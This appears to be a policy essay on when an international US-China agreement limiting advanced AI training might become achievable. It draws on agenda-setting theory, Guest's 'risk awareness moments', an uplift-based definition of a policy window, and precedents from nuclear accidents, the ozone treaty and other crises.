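# Windows of opportunity for an international AI agreement: how to define them, how often they open, and whether anyone can open them

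## Why the timing of an AI agreement matters

In an international AI agreement, two or more governments accept common commitments on how they, or the companies they regulate, develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments have concluded several broad agreements since 2019, but none limits the training of the most capable systems. Researchers and campaigners who want such a limit have to decide when to press for it as well as what to ask for. An agreement that requires major concessions from rival powers usually has little chance, however good the draft, but the same draft may have a real chance after a shock or a change of leaders. A window of opportunity is a limited period in which pushing for an agreement is much more likely to succeed than usual.

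An agreement can come too late as well as too early, because governments may lose the means to restrain advanced AI while they wait for a window. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists four kinds of development that could make restraint infeasible: governments could lose control of specialised AI chips, limits on computing power could stop catching dangerous systems, someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model before restraints are in place, or politics could turn against restraint.

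### From a shared statement to a verified treaty

The weakest agreements only record a common intention. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, the main product of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government convened in November 2023. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* describes the declaration as a statement of intent. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists similar efforts, including the OECD's AI principles of 2019 and the G7's Hiroshima process of 2023. It reports that many researchers find these efforts insufficient because so many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

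Leaders can also reach an agreement without writing it down. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

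An incident hotline is a little more concrete. At a summit in Washington two months earlier, the same two leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country can build.

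More demanding agreements would require governments to give something up. *The Closing Window* suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and keep each other updated on what their unreleased systems can do, since both would need this information to judge when mutual restraint had become necessary.

The most demanding kind of agreement is a treaty that limits training runs and lets outsiders check compliance. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and most treaty proposals regulate runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip carries out. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and inspectors could find and count the chips because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply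 chain. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports from developers only above 10²⁶, so the strictest proposal would cover models trained with a hundred-thousandth of that computing power. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train a model, and a few add another, above which nobody could.

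Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of the models, security and management of developers above a threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter plan. In its second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs in advance. They would then negotiate a ban on training above a "Strict Threshold", with monitoring of chip production, checks on how the chips are used, and restrictions on research.

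Any such number would soon be out of date, because programmers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing. A threshold that covers the dangerous systems one year may miss them the next, and some researchers would revise it every couple of months. Diplomats might have to rewrite a text drafted for one window before the next one opens.

### Why the United States and China

Domestic law could in principle do much of this. Scholefield and colleagues give the usual reasons for also wanting an international agreement: the hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance will probably require countries to cooperate; harm from AI will cross borders; and a government that fears falling behind its rivals may neglect safety.

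Each reason points to the United States and China. *The Closing Window* calls them the dominant actors in both AI development and geopolitics. They are also adversaries, which makes a race between them more likely and a bargain to end it harder to reach. Other governments could draft a treaty without them, but would have no good way to make either join. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wrote before a Trump–Xi summit in May that the global conversation needs the two countries to build its foundation.

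Singer thought there would never be a good time for the United States and China to talk about AI, but that 2026 was a much better time than 2024. Their first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. According to Singer's Carnegie Endowment (2026) article, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

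### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government, published the best-known account of why a proposal fails in one year and passes in another in 1984. He described three streams that run separately. In the problem stream, the attention of politicians and the public shifts abruptly between issues, often after an accident or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists revise solutions over years until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood, which determine whether policymakers have the motive and the opportunity to act. Major change becomes possible when all three streams meet. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that many such windows open but most close before anyone uses them.

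In Britain, for example, a new government was unwilling to invest in nationalised industries, which gave it both a problem and a motive for privatisation. Selling the industries was the solution, but this was technically easier for telecoms than for the railways, and the same political opening had different effects on the two. Zahariadis found that in Germany the window for privatisation came instead from the reunification of East and West.

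The streams move at different speeds. Attention to a problem can rise overnight and fade within weeks, but a serious proposal takes years to develop, so somebody has to prepare the solution before the problem becomes urgent. Kingdon called people who do this, and who then attach their solution to whatever problem comes along, policy entrepreneurs. They can be elected politicians, heads of interest groups or academics. They try out ideas on colleagues and circulate papers and draft bills while they wait for a window to open. When it does, they need access to the people in power, persistence and a fair amount of luck.

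Kingdon studied policymaking in Washington, but an AI agreement would require favourable politics in two capitals at once and a single solution that suits both. Researchers have applied his three streams to at least 65 countries and to bodies such as the EU and the UN, but Cairney and Zahariadis concede that the flexibility that allows this also makes the theory hard to test. Later writers have made the theory more precise. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a version that separates an "agenda window", in which a proposal gets a hearing, from a "decision window", in which the authorities may adopt it. Two governments could therefore open talks on AI while still being far from signing an agreement.

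### Windows that arrive and windows that people make

Economists and political scientists call an event exogenous for an actor if it arises independently of what that actor does, and endogenous if it arises at least partly because of what the actor does. A summit is endogenous for the president who convened it but exogenous for a research institute that had no part in arranging it. An earthquake is exogenous for everybody, though the political response to it may not be. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland, who found that crises and accidents do not open policy windows automatically. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise when a crisis or accident happens.

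Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs mostly wait for a window to open. More recent studies in Signé's review describe people who try to create one, for instance by advancing a contested proposal in small steps so that decision-makers commit to each piece before they see the whole. If outside events alone open windows, it makes sense for anyone with limited time and money to prepare and keep watch, but if people can help open them, some of that effort might go into doing so.

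### Guest's advice of 2023

Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, had to take a position on this in his 2023 report on AI agreements. He wanted to know how achievable a demanding agreement would be and what could make it more achievable. His readers were mainly people who work on AI policy out of concern for humanity's long-term future, a field of about 100 people at the time.

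The agreement Guest studied is called CHARTS, short for "Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards". It would include the United States and China and would forbid governments and companies from carrying out training runs that are highly likely to produce powerful misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Regulators can't measure that likelihood directly, so they would use proxies such as the size of the run or the use of risky training methods. Mechanisms on the chips themselves, on-site inspections and dedicated institutions would verify compliance. Members might also have to stop exporting AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Guest did not require a formal treaty, and he thought that such an agreement, if it came about, was at least 40% likely to start as something less formal.

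Governments do not accept burdens of this kind in ordinary times. Guest calls the change that would be needed a risk awareness moment, the point after which concern about extreme AI risks runs so high in some relevant audience that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". The audience might be a country's policy elite, its public or the heads of the leading AI companies. Extreme measures are ones that had seemed unthinkable or that impose very heavy burdens. Guest thought it about 90% likely that CHARTS would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about 60% likely that it would also need one among the general public. These estimates are his own judgement and do not rest on a dataset. He reasoned that a moment in one country might be enough because a government that badly wanted an agreement could offer the other side concessions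 on unrelated matters.

The idea overlaps with that of a warning shot, an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger vivid. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), a shorter post on the concept, Guest explains why he wanted a separate term. A warning shot implies a particular event and a sudden change of mind, but concern could also build gradually through books, speeches or the example of other countries. Concern does not guarantee action, because two frightened governments may still distrust each other too much to reach an agreement, and some people who come to see the dangers of AI will also see its benefits and decide that the risk is worth taking. Guest also suspected that the time for action would be short, since AI powerful enough to alarm a government might not be far from AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

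The field was small enough that a serious push for CHARTS would absorb a large part of it. He therefore advised people to research strategy, write concrete proposals and keep watch unless an exceptional window arose, meaning an opportunity he expected in fewer than one in ten possible worlds. In a footnote he conceded that this made windows sound as if they arose entirely from outside causes, when people could presumably make them more likely. The post on risk awareness moments makes the same concession and warns that raising the alarm could also create hype, draw in reckless developers and speed up the technology.

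Guest believed CHARTS would be very beneficial, though he mostly left that question aside, and the benefit is disputed. Singer would refuse any deal that traded access to chips for Chinese safety commitments, and regards a grand bargain as "neither realistic nor desirable". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit US-China talks to a modest exchange of technical best practices. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expected Beijing to negotiate on AI safety in bad faith and recommended a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Someone who shares McGuire's view would see a burst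 of enthusiasm for a sweeping deal as a hazard. One can still study how often such bursts occur and what causes them without deciding whether they are welcome.

Anyone who wants to follow Guest's advice needs to know what counts as an exceptional window to recognise one. They also need some idea of how likely one is, because it makes little sense to spend years preparing for an opportunity that will almost certainly never come. And they need to know whether leaders, officials or campaigners can open a window themselves, because if they can, trying to open one may be better than watching for one.

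## What counts as an exceptional window

In a footnote, Guest defined an exceptional window as an opportunity "that I expect to happen in fewer than 10% of possible worlds", meaning one with a probability below 10%. Pushing for an agreement within about the next two years would also have to be "particularly tractable or desirable". His only example was world leaders seriously expressing interest in AI safety agreements.

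Guest thought the equivalent of about eight full-time people should work on international agreements over the following two years, and perhaps 20 to 30 if an exceptional window opened. His readers only needed to know when to drop the default plan, so the rough description in his footnote was enough. Anyone who wants to estimate how likely such windows are, or to tell whether one has opened, needs a more exact description.

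### Ambiguities in the footnote

Guest did not say whether the 10% limit applies to each kind of opportunity or to all of them together. An opportunity might arise because leaders take an interest, a disaster frightens voters, or a new government reverses its predecessor's policy. Suppose there are ten such possibilities, each independent and with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so it would not be surprising if one did, even though each would count as exceptional on its own. If the limit covers all ten together, each can have a probability of only about 1%.

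The total also depends on whether the kinds are independent. If all ten depended on the same thaw in US-China relations and occurred together or not at all, the total would still be 5%. Another drawback of applying the limit to each kind separately is that any opportunity becomes improbable if described in enough detail. Two presidents proposing talks in Geneva in March, for example, is less likely than two presidents proposing talks. A limit on the total avoids this problem, and the total probability is also what someone deciding whether to prepare would want to know.

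The two-year limit could apply to when the opportunity arises, when the push takes place, or when governments conclude the agreement. The last reading fits poorly with Guest's forecast that an agreement like CHARTS would take around four years to reach after a risk awareness moment. He probably meant the push, since his staffing advice covered two years. On any reading, the period ended in 2025, so anyone applying the advice now needs a new starting date and a new forecast.

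Guest also joined "tractable" to "desirable" with an "or", although an agreement can become more desirable without becoming more tractable, and vice versa. If a laboratory found, during a military standoff between the United States and China, that its next model could escape human control, an agreement would be more desirable than before but harder to get. If two presidents badly wanted a success to announce, they would sign almost anything on AI, including a text that fixed a useless training threshold for ten years. A campaign for an agreement would then be easy to win but might do harm. The word "window" fits the chance of success better than the value of success, which should be estimated separately.

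The rarity condition has a different problem, because the 10% describes Guest's expectations in 2023 as much as it describes the world. A forecaster might give a 5% chance that two presidents will discuss AI at length in the next two years, then raise it to 90% once their offices announce a summit with AI on the agenda. The opportunity would then no longer meet the definition, though it would be much more useful. Well-informed observers would also rarely encounter exceptional windows, however often badly informed observers did, because they would usually see them coming. The definition can avoid this problem by fixing the date of the forecast, so that a window counts as exceptional if its probability was below 10% when somebody made the plan that it disrupts.

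The example of interested leaders is also vague, because Guest did not specify which leaders, what would make their interest serious, or whether it had to concern an agreement like CHARTS. The agreement on human involvement in military AI that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen summit might count as such interest, although it does not limit training runs.

### Events, thresholds, periods and perceptions

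Several terms close in meaning to "window" refer to different kinds of thing. A warning shot, for example, is an event. If an AI system outside anyone's control disabled payment networks in American and Chinese cities for two days, the outage would be a warning shot, but it might not make any agreement more likely.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, lists the other conditions for such an event to lead to effective action. The event would have to come early enough for governments to react, and be vivid, sudden and well outside what people had thought plausible. People would have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody would need a workable response ready. A pandemic that began with AI-assisted work on a pathogen could kill millions and still not meet these conditions. Investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments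 might well respond by using more AI against the disease. The success of new military software could also fail to serve as a warning, because officers who see it win will want more of it. The post argues for an immediate halt to frontier AI development, and pessimism about waiting for warning shots helps its case, but the difficulty of attribution would affect a more modest agreement too.

A risk awareness moment occurs when concern in a particular audience reaches a threshold. The imagined outage would produce one only if, for instance, senior officials in Washington came to regard extreme measures as possible. Which audience matters depends on the agreement. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, Guest suggests that a safety agreement between AI laboratories might require a moment only among the laboratories' leaders. His definition gives the moment a beginning but no end, so it can't define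 a window.

An agreement would not necessarily follow, either. Guest considered a future in which policy elites and the public in both the United States and China had passed the threshold and people worried about AI were pushing hard for an agreement. He still put the chance that the two countries would seriously negotiate for CHARTS at around 40%. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow.

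Kingdon's windows are periods of time. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) explain in *Travelling Far and Wide?* that a window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream but not in the policy stream, however good the specialists' new ideas are. In 2015, Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer added a second stage, the decision window, which begins once a proposal is on the agenda. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg (2024) describe in *Alive and Kicking at 40* how politicians at that stage use concessions, package deals and manipulation to win over or get round people with a veto.

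After the outage, the two presidents might put AI at the top of their next meeting, which would open an agenda window. A treaty limiting training runs would still need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. A less formal agreement might not, so the same crisis could open a decision window for it but not for the treaty. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, note that the number of actors with a veto affects how long a window has to stay open for policy to change.

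A critical juncture is also a period, which Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely than before or afterwards to affect some later outcome. It only has to be short compared with its effects, so a decade can qualify if the effects last a century. A period can be critical for one institution and unimportant for another. An upheaval that remakes a country's party system may leave its type of regime unchanged, and the imagined outage might settle how governments treat AI in finance for decades without affecting training runs. Capoccia and Kelemen call a period a critical juncture even if the old arrangements survive, as long as change was a real possibility.

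In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) defines a moment as ripe for negotiation when both sides in a conflict hold two beliefs. The first is that they are in a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that is painful to both and that neither can escape by escalating to victory. The second is that a negotiated way out is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it. A recent or approaching catastrophe can make the stalemate more painful but is not essential. If leaders don't feel stuck, the moment isn't ripe, however hopeless their position looks to outsiders. Zartman considers ripeness necessary for serious negotiations to begin, but it does not guarantee that they will begin or succeed.

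Zartman's examples are mostly wars, and competition over AI doesn't fit the theory neatly. The competition isn't a stalemate as long as either government thinks it can win, and most of the pain is still to come. The nearest precedent in Zartman's chapter is South Africa, where the two sides negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because they foresaw a catastrophe, not because of the casualties at the time.

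The theory also conflicts with Guest's view that a frightened government could win over a confident rival with concessions on other matters, because a moment is ripe only if both sides are hurting. But Zartman allows them to hurt to different degrees and for different reasons, so such a bargain could fit the theory if, say, American fear of AI coincided with Chinese frustration over chip export controls. Guest also expected alarm to spread, and was around 70% confident that if American policy elites had a risk awareness moment, their Chinese counterparts would have one within a year.

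### The problem of hindsight

People tend to apply all of these terms once they know what happened. Historians find a window when governments have signed a treaty and decide that none was open when talks have failed. Such explanations can never be wrong, and they don't help anyone watching for the next opportunity. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that scholars too often use critical junctures as a deus ex machina. Hindsight is almost part of the concept. *Critical Junctures*, a later chapter by Capoccia, says that the various definitions all focus on events in the distant past that had a crucial effect later. Weible and Cairney (2022) make a related criticism of Kingdon's theory in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, writing that most scholars who use it fail to explain what its metaphor of streams and windows means.

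One way to avoid a circular definition is to describe the window without mentioning its result. Zartman argues that ripeness is not circular because researchers can look for its components whether or not negotiations follow. They can collect figures on casualties and costs, along with leaders' statements that they are in pain, that they cannot bear further escalation, or that a deal with the other side is possible. Zartman suggests that such research could establish why Bosnia was not ripe for a settlement in the summer of 1994 but was ripe in November 1995. However, he was writing in 2000, when it was already known which of those mediation attempts had worked. In a fairer test, researchers would judge ripeness using only documents written before the outcome.

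Capoccia and Kelemen recommend studying near misses, when change was possible and politicians considered it but the old arrangement survived. In earlier work on Europe between the wars, Capoccia compared democracies that collapsed in a crisis with democracies that survived one. Studying only the collapses would have made it harder to tell which decisions mattered. Capoccia and Kelemen also want researchers to reconstruct each choice as it looked at the time, including the options that leaders considered and narrowly rejected.

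Kingdon's successors have written hypotheses that evidence could contradict. The central one is that an issue is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, all three streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite reviews that found 645 articles applying the theory between 2000 and 2022. The vast majority are case studies, and Zohlnhöfer and Herweg concede that a careless scholar can still use the theory to tell a story.

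These methods make it possible to define a window independently of its outcome, but not to predict when one will open. Zartman accepts this limit in his own theory of ripe moments. Guest's advice to keep watch depends on recognising a window while it is open. That can be hard, because leaders may feign interest, and Zartman warns that at the outset it is difficult to tell sincere negotiations from a pause to rest and rearm. Whether an agreement follows is also weak evidence of whether there was a window. If a push during a window has a 25% chance of producing an agreement, about three in four such windows will close without one, and an observer who judged each by its result would wrongly conclude that most of them had never existed.

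### A definition based on the difference a push makes

A person deciding whether to campaign for an agreement needs to know how much difference the campaign would make. Call this difference U, for uplift:

U = P(agreement if the group pushes) − P(agreement if the group does not push)

Each P is the probability that governments reach a particular agreement by a particular date. A window is a period in which U exceeds a stated threshold, such as five percentage points. Three invented cases illustrate the definition.

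| Situation | Chance without a push | Chance with a push | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| A window | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| An agreement coming anyway | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

In ordinary times, the push doubles the chance of an agreement, but a hundred such pushes would produce only one extra agreement on average. In the window, a hundred pushes would produce fifteen extra agreements. When an agreement is coming anyway, campaigners will probably see one, but they will have had little to do with it. Ranking the cases only by the chance of an agreement would put that case first and send people where they were least needed.

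The nearest precedent for U is Capoccia and Kelemen's formula for how critical a juncture was. One part of it, the probability jump, is (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁), where P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture and P₁ is its probability afterwards. They multiply this by the logarithm of T₁/T₀, where T₀ is the length of the juncture and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, so a juncture scores higher if it was brief and the outcome came much later. They offer the formula as an aid to clear thinking and do not expect historians to calculate scores.

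The probability jump compares two times, whereas U compares two courses of action at the same time. Suppose the chance of an agreement had been 1% shortly before both the second and the third case, and the group pushed in both. The jump is about 0.10 for the window, where the chance rises to 25%, and about 0.41 for the agreement that was coming anyway, where it rises to 62%. The jump is therefore larger in the case where the push achieved less. That is reasonable for a historian, since the presidents' own choices may have raised the chance from 1% to 60%, but it would mislead a campaigner who arrived after the presidents had chosen.

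The value of U therefore depends on who is pushing for change. In *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, Haacke (2021) studies the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards military-run Myanmar and argues that foreign-policy windows can be small or large. Their size depends partly on the position and access of the people who want the change, and also on how contested the existing policy is, geopolitical pressures and the ideas that guide foreign policy. The same week might be a window for a national security adviser but not for a research institute.

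Whether a period counts as a window depends just as much on the agreement. In the third case, governments may be 60% likely to sign a declaration of principles whatever campaigners do. If campaigners push, the chance that the text provides for inspections might still rise from 5% to 20%. The period would then be a window for inspections, with a U of 15 points, but not for the declaration.

Any threshold is partly a convention. A push is worth making if U multiplied by the value of the agreement exceeds the cost, including the other work that people give up. If the agreement is worth 20 times the cost, the push breaks even when U is five percentage points. Somebody who expects an agreement to prevent human extinction might value it at thousands of times the cost, and would then find a push worthwhile even in ordinary times. That may be a good reason to push, but a fixed threshold reserves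 the word "window" for unusual periods.

Nobody can observe U directly, because the group either pushes or doesn't. Forecasters can estimate the two probabilities separately, and comparing similar cases provides a partial check, since what might have happened in one country sometimes did happen in another. Guest's 40% forecast assumes a hard push, and he gave no figure for the same circumstances without one. U can be negative if a push backfires. Guest had heard that the Slaughterbots campaign against autonomous weapons led to some loss of credibility with people in the US government, who found it sensationalist.

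Guest's term can now be restated as two separate conditions. An exceptional window for CHARTS is a period in which U for CHARTS exceeds five points, and which forecasters, on the date of the plan, thought less than 10% likely to begin within two years. The first condition concerns how much a push could achieve, and the second concerns how unexpected the opportunity was. The 10% covers all the ways such a period could begin, combined, so dividing them into finer categories doesn't change whether a period qualifies.

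### Signs to watch for

People watching for a window need evidence they can see before an agreement exists. Some of that evidence comes from scheduled events. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım write that the problems that open windows are unpredictable, unlike political openings such as regular elections. Summits are also scheduled, but their dates can change. According to SIPRI, the third summit on responsible military AI slipped from September 2025 to February 2026.

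The signs of an open window will differ between China and the United States. Herweg and colleagues expect a problem to open a window in an autocracy when it threatens the leader's position or the regime's stability. They expect a political window to open when the leader or other senior figures change, or when the mood shifts among the public or the elite whose support the leader needs. They cite the reforms that followed when Deng Xiaoping came to power in China and Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union. Where the state restricts the media, the people who raise a problem are likely to be officials or members of the leader's circle, and they address the leader rather than the public. A lack of public debate in China would therefore be weak evidence that the leadership was unconcerned. New appointments and the writings of well-placed advisers would be better evidence of its views. These hypotheses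 come from theory and a few scattered case studies, none of which concerns AI.

Incidents are another source of evidence, but governments have no agreed way to grade them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for international coordination. It proposes a common framework that would leave each country free to choose its own response. Compatible criteria in Washington and Beijing would themselves be a sign of a window, because the two governments would need to define an incident before they could agree to notify each other of one.

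The table lists possible signs and the agreement each would favour. None of the signs measures U, so anyone watching for them would still have to judge how much a push could add.

| Sign | Agreement it would be a window for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A summit has AI on its agenda, and officials are already exchanging drafts | A joint declaration | The leaders may sign it whether or not anyone pushes |
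| Both governments adopt compatible criteria for serious AI incidents | An incident-notification agreement | Each may intend to report only the other's failures |
| Both send technical experts with authority to negotiate | An exchange of information on data centres or safety testing | Either side may mainly want to learn about the other's systems |
| Senior figures in both capitals call uncontrolled AI a threat to their own security or political stability | Talks about limits on training, though not yet the limits themselves | Each may conclude that it has to win the race |
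| Leaders on both sides say that neither can win safely and that the other might keep a bargain | A reciprocal limit on the largest training runs | The statements may be a way to gain time |
| Those statements continue, and both governments allow trial inspections of data centres or chips | A verified agreement such as CHARTS | The trials may leave out secret facilities |

The third sign was missing from the 2024 Geneva talks, where only the Americans brought technical experts. Trial inspections, unlike the other signs, belong to Kingdon's policy stream, so in his theory they can't open a window, but they could raise U a great deal once something else had opened one. For CHARTS in particular, a sign in one capital should change an estimate only a little until a similar one appears in the other.

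Watchers can guard against hindsight bias by writing down in advance which signs would change their estimate of U, for which agreement, and by how much. If the signs appear and no agreement follows, they can check whether their estimates were too high instead of deciding that the window never opened.

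## When crises have led to international agreements

Many people who work on AI governance expect a disaster to open the window for an international agreement. They argue that AI risk sounds abstract until something terrible happens, and that governments will then agree to things they had refused for years. The law professor Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis", and that the League of Nations would not have existed without the First World War, nor the United Nations without the Second.

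The world wars are evidence that the largest agreements rarely come without a crisis. They don't show how often a crisis leads to an agreement, because that also depends on how many crises led to none. Chesterman himself gives the example of climate change, on which scientists largely agree but governments still find it hard to act.

### How a crisis could break a deadlock

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes in detail how this might work for AI. It first explains why the United States and China have no binding agreement now. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it sees no reason to constrain them through a treaty. China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a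 trained model.

On this account, governments would find it harder to do nothing after an event like the imagined outage of payment networks, because inaction had already hurt voters and businesses and might hurt them again. Authority would then concentrate in a few bodies, such as a president's office, a finance ministry or a technical agency. Companies and departments that can normally block a new rule would lose some of that power. Officials would have days to make decisions that usually take years, and they would start to see coordination with other governments as a solution instead of a burden.

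Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis leads to governance only under certain conditions. Somebody has to present the event as a shared danger rather than one company's blunder, and others have to accept the authority of whoever takes charge. A forum or legal procedure must already exist, because crises speed up the use of such mechanisms but rarely create them. Reforms last only if enough powerful groups have an interest in keeping them. The opportunity is also short, because attention moves on and the old interests regroup. Past crises have often produced some form of governance, but it has not reliably been good.

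This describes what happens within a state better than what happens between states. An emergency may let an American president overrule a reluctant department, but it gives the president no authority over the Chinese government. Greater power and shorter deadlines also help presidents do what they already wanted, which might be to build AI faster.

### Three nuclear accidents

In 2025, The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, compared some of the best-known crises to see which had led to international agreements. The three nuclear accidents it included come closest to a controlled comparison, because they involved the same industry and the same international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

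On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operator errors partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the American industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments sent observers, read the American reports and reviewed their own rules. They did not negotiate a treaty, because the accident had exposed failures that the United States could correct by itself.

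A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant measured abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Fallout spread as far as Scandinavia and Germany. No treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. Within five months, governments had adopted two binding conventions through the IAEA, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

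Chernobyl is the best case for the common belief that crises lead to agreements, but the conventions that followed required little. They oblige governments to report an accident and make it easier to send help, but they don't limit how anyone builds or runs a reactor. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up, if it had firm rules about when to use it. A verified limit on training runs, such as CHARTS, would require both sides to give up far more.

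The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. Severity alone therefore can't determine whether an accident leads to a binding agreement. Two likely reasons for the difference are that much less of the damage crossed a border and that the notification and assistance conventions already existed, so there was no equally obvious gap to fill.

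An accident can also influence policy only after the next one happens. The inspection institute that American companies founded after Three Mile Island became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry formed after Chernobyl. *The transformative potential of disasters* (Nohrstedt, 2022) calls this pattern "lagged effects", in which experience builds up over several disasters until policy changes. Its three other scenarios are immediate reform, a burst of activity that fades, and a run of disasters so frequent that responding to them leaves no time for reform.

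### An ozone hole, a banking crisis, a cyberattack and a pandemic

Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that industrial chemicals called CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty has since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

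According to The Option Space, the discovery had this effect because almost everything else was already in place. The UN Environment Programme provided a forum. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. The draft treaty included trade sanctions and let members start with modest limits and tighten them later. Two individuals also mattered. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, persuaded an administration that disliked regulation to back a strong treaty, and Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN programme, brokered the compromises. Montreal is the only one of these cases in which governments agreed to give up a valuable technology, and by then its main producers had substitutes to sell.

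The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets. It struck all the major economies at once, and officials understood fairly well how panic spread from bank to bank. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to act quickly. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, the Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker body, and regulators wrote Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. The United States and China both follow Basel III, although it is not a treaty and each country puts the rules into its own law. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

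In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and did around $8 billion of damage worldwide. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, and the attack helped states clarify that hospitals and other critical services should be off limits. But the attack led to very little international governance, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the absence of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. The attack was also less alarming because Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier and one researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

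COVID-19 was by far the largest of these crises, with more than 7 million officially counted deaths. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, the United States does not take part, and governments have not yet agreed on how they will share samples of dangerous pathogens.

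Sources disagree about whether the pandemic counts as a success. The Option Space calls the pandemic agreement the first binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness, while Wilkinson and colleagues treat the same crisis as a failure that produced little or no durable international architecture. Earlier outbreaks are also hard to classify. After SARS in 2003, governments strengthened the International Health Regulations, which are binding, but The Option Space doesn't count this as a new treaty. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, governments signed no binding agreement.

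### Five proposed conditions

The Option Space concludes that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an agreement if five conditions already hold:

- an established institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- governments' incentives are aligned;
- a technical or political solution is available.

The table applies the conditions to the seven cases. Where the two studies give an answer, the entries follow it. The other entries are inferences from facts the studies report.

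| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned incentives | Available solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
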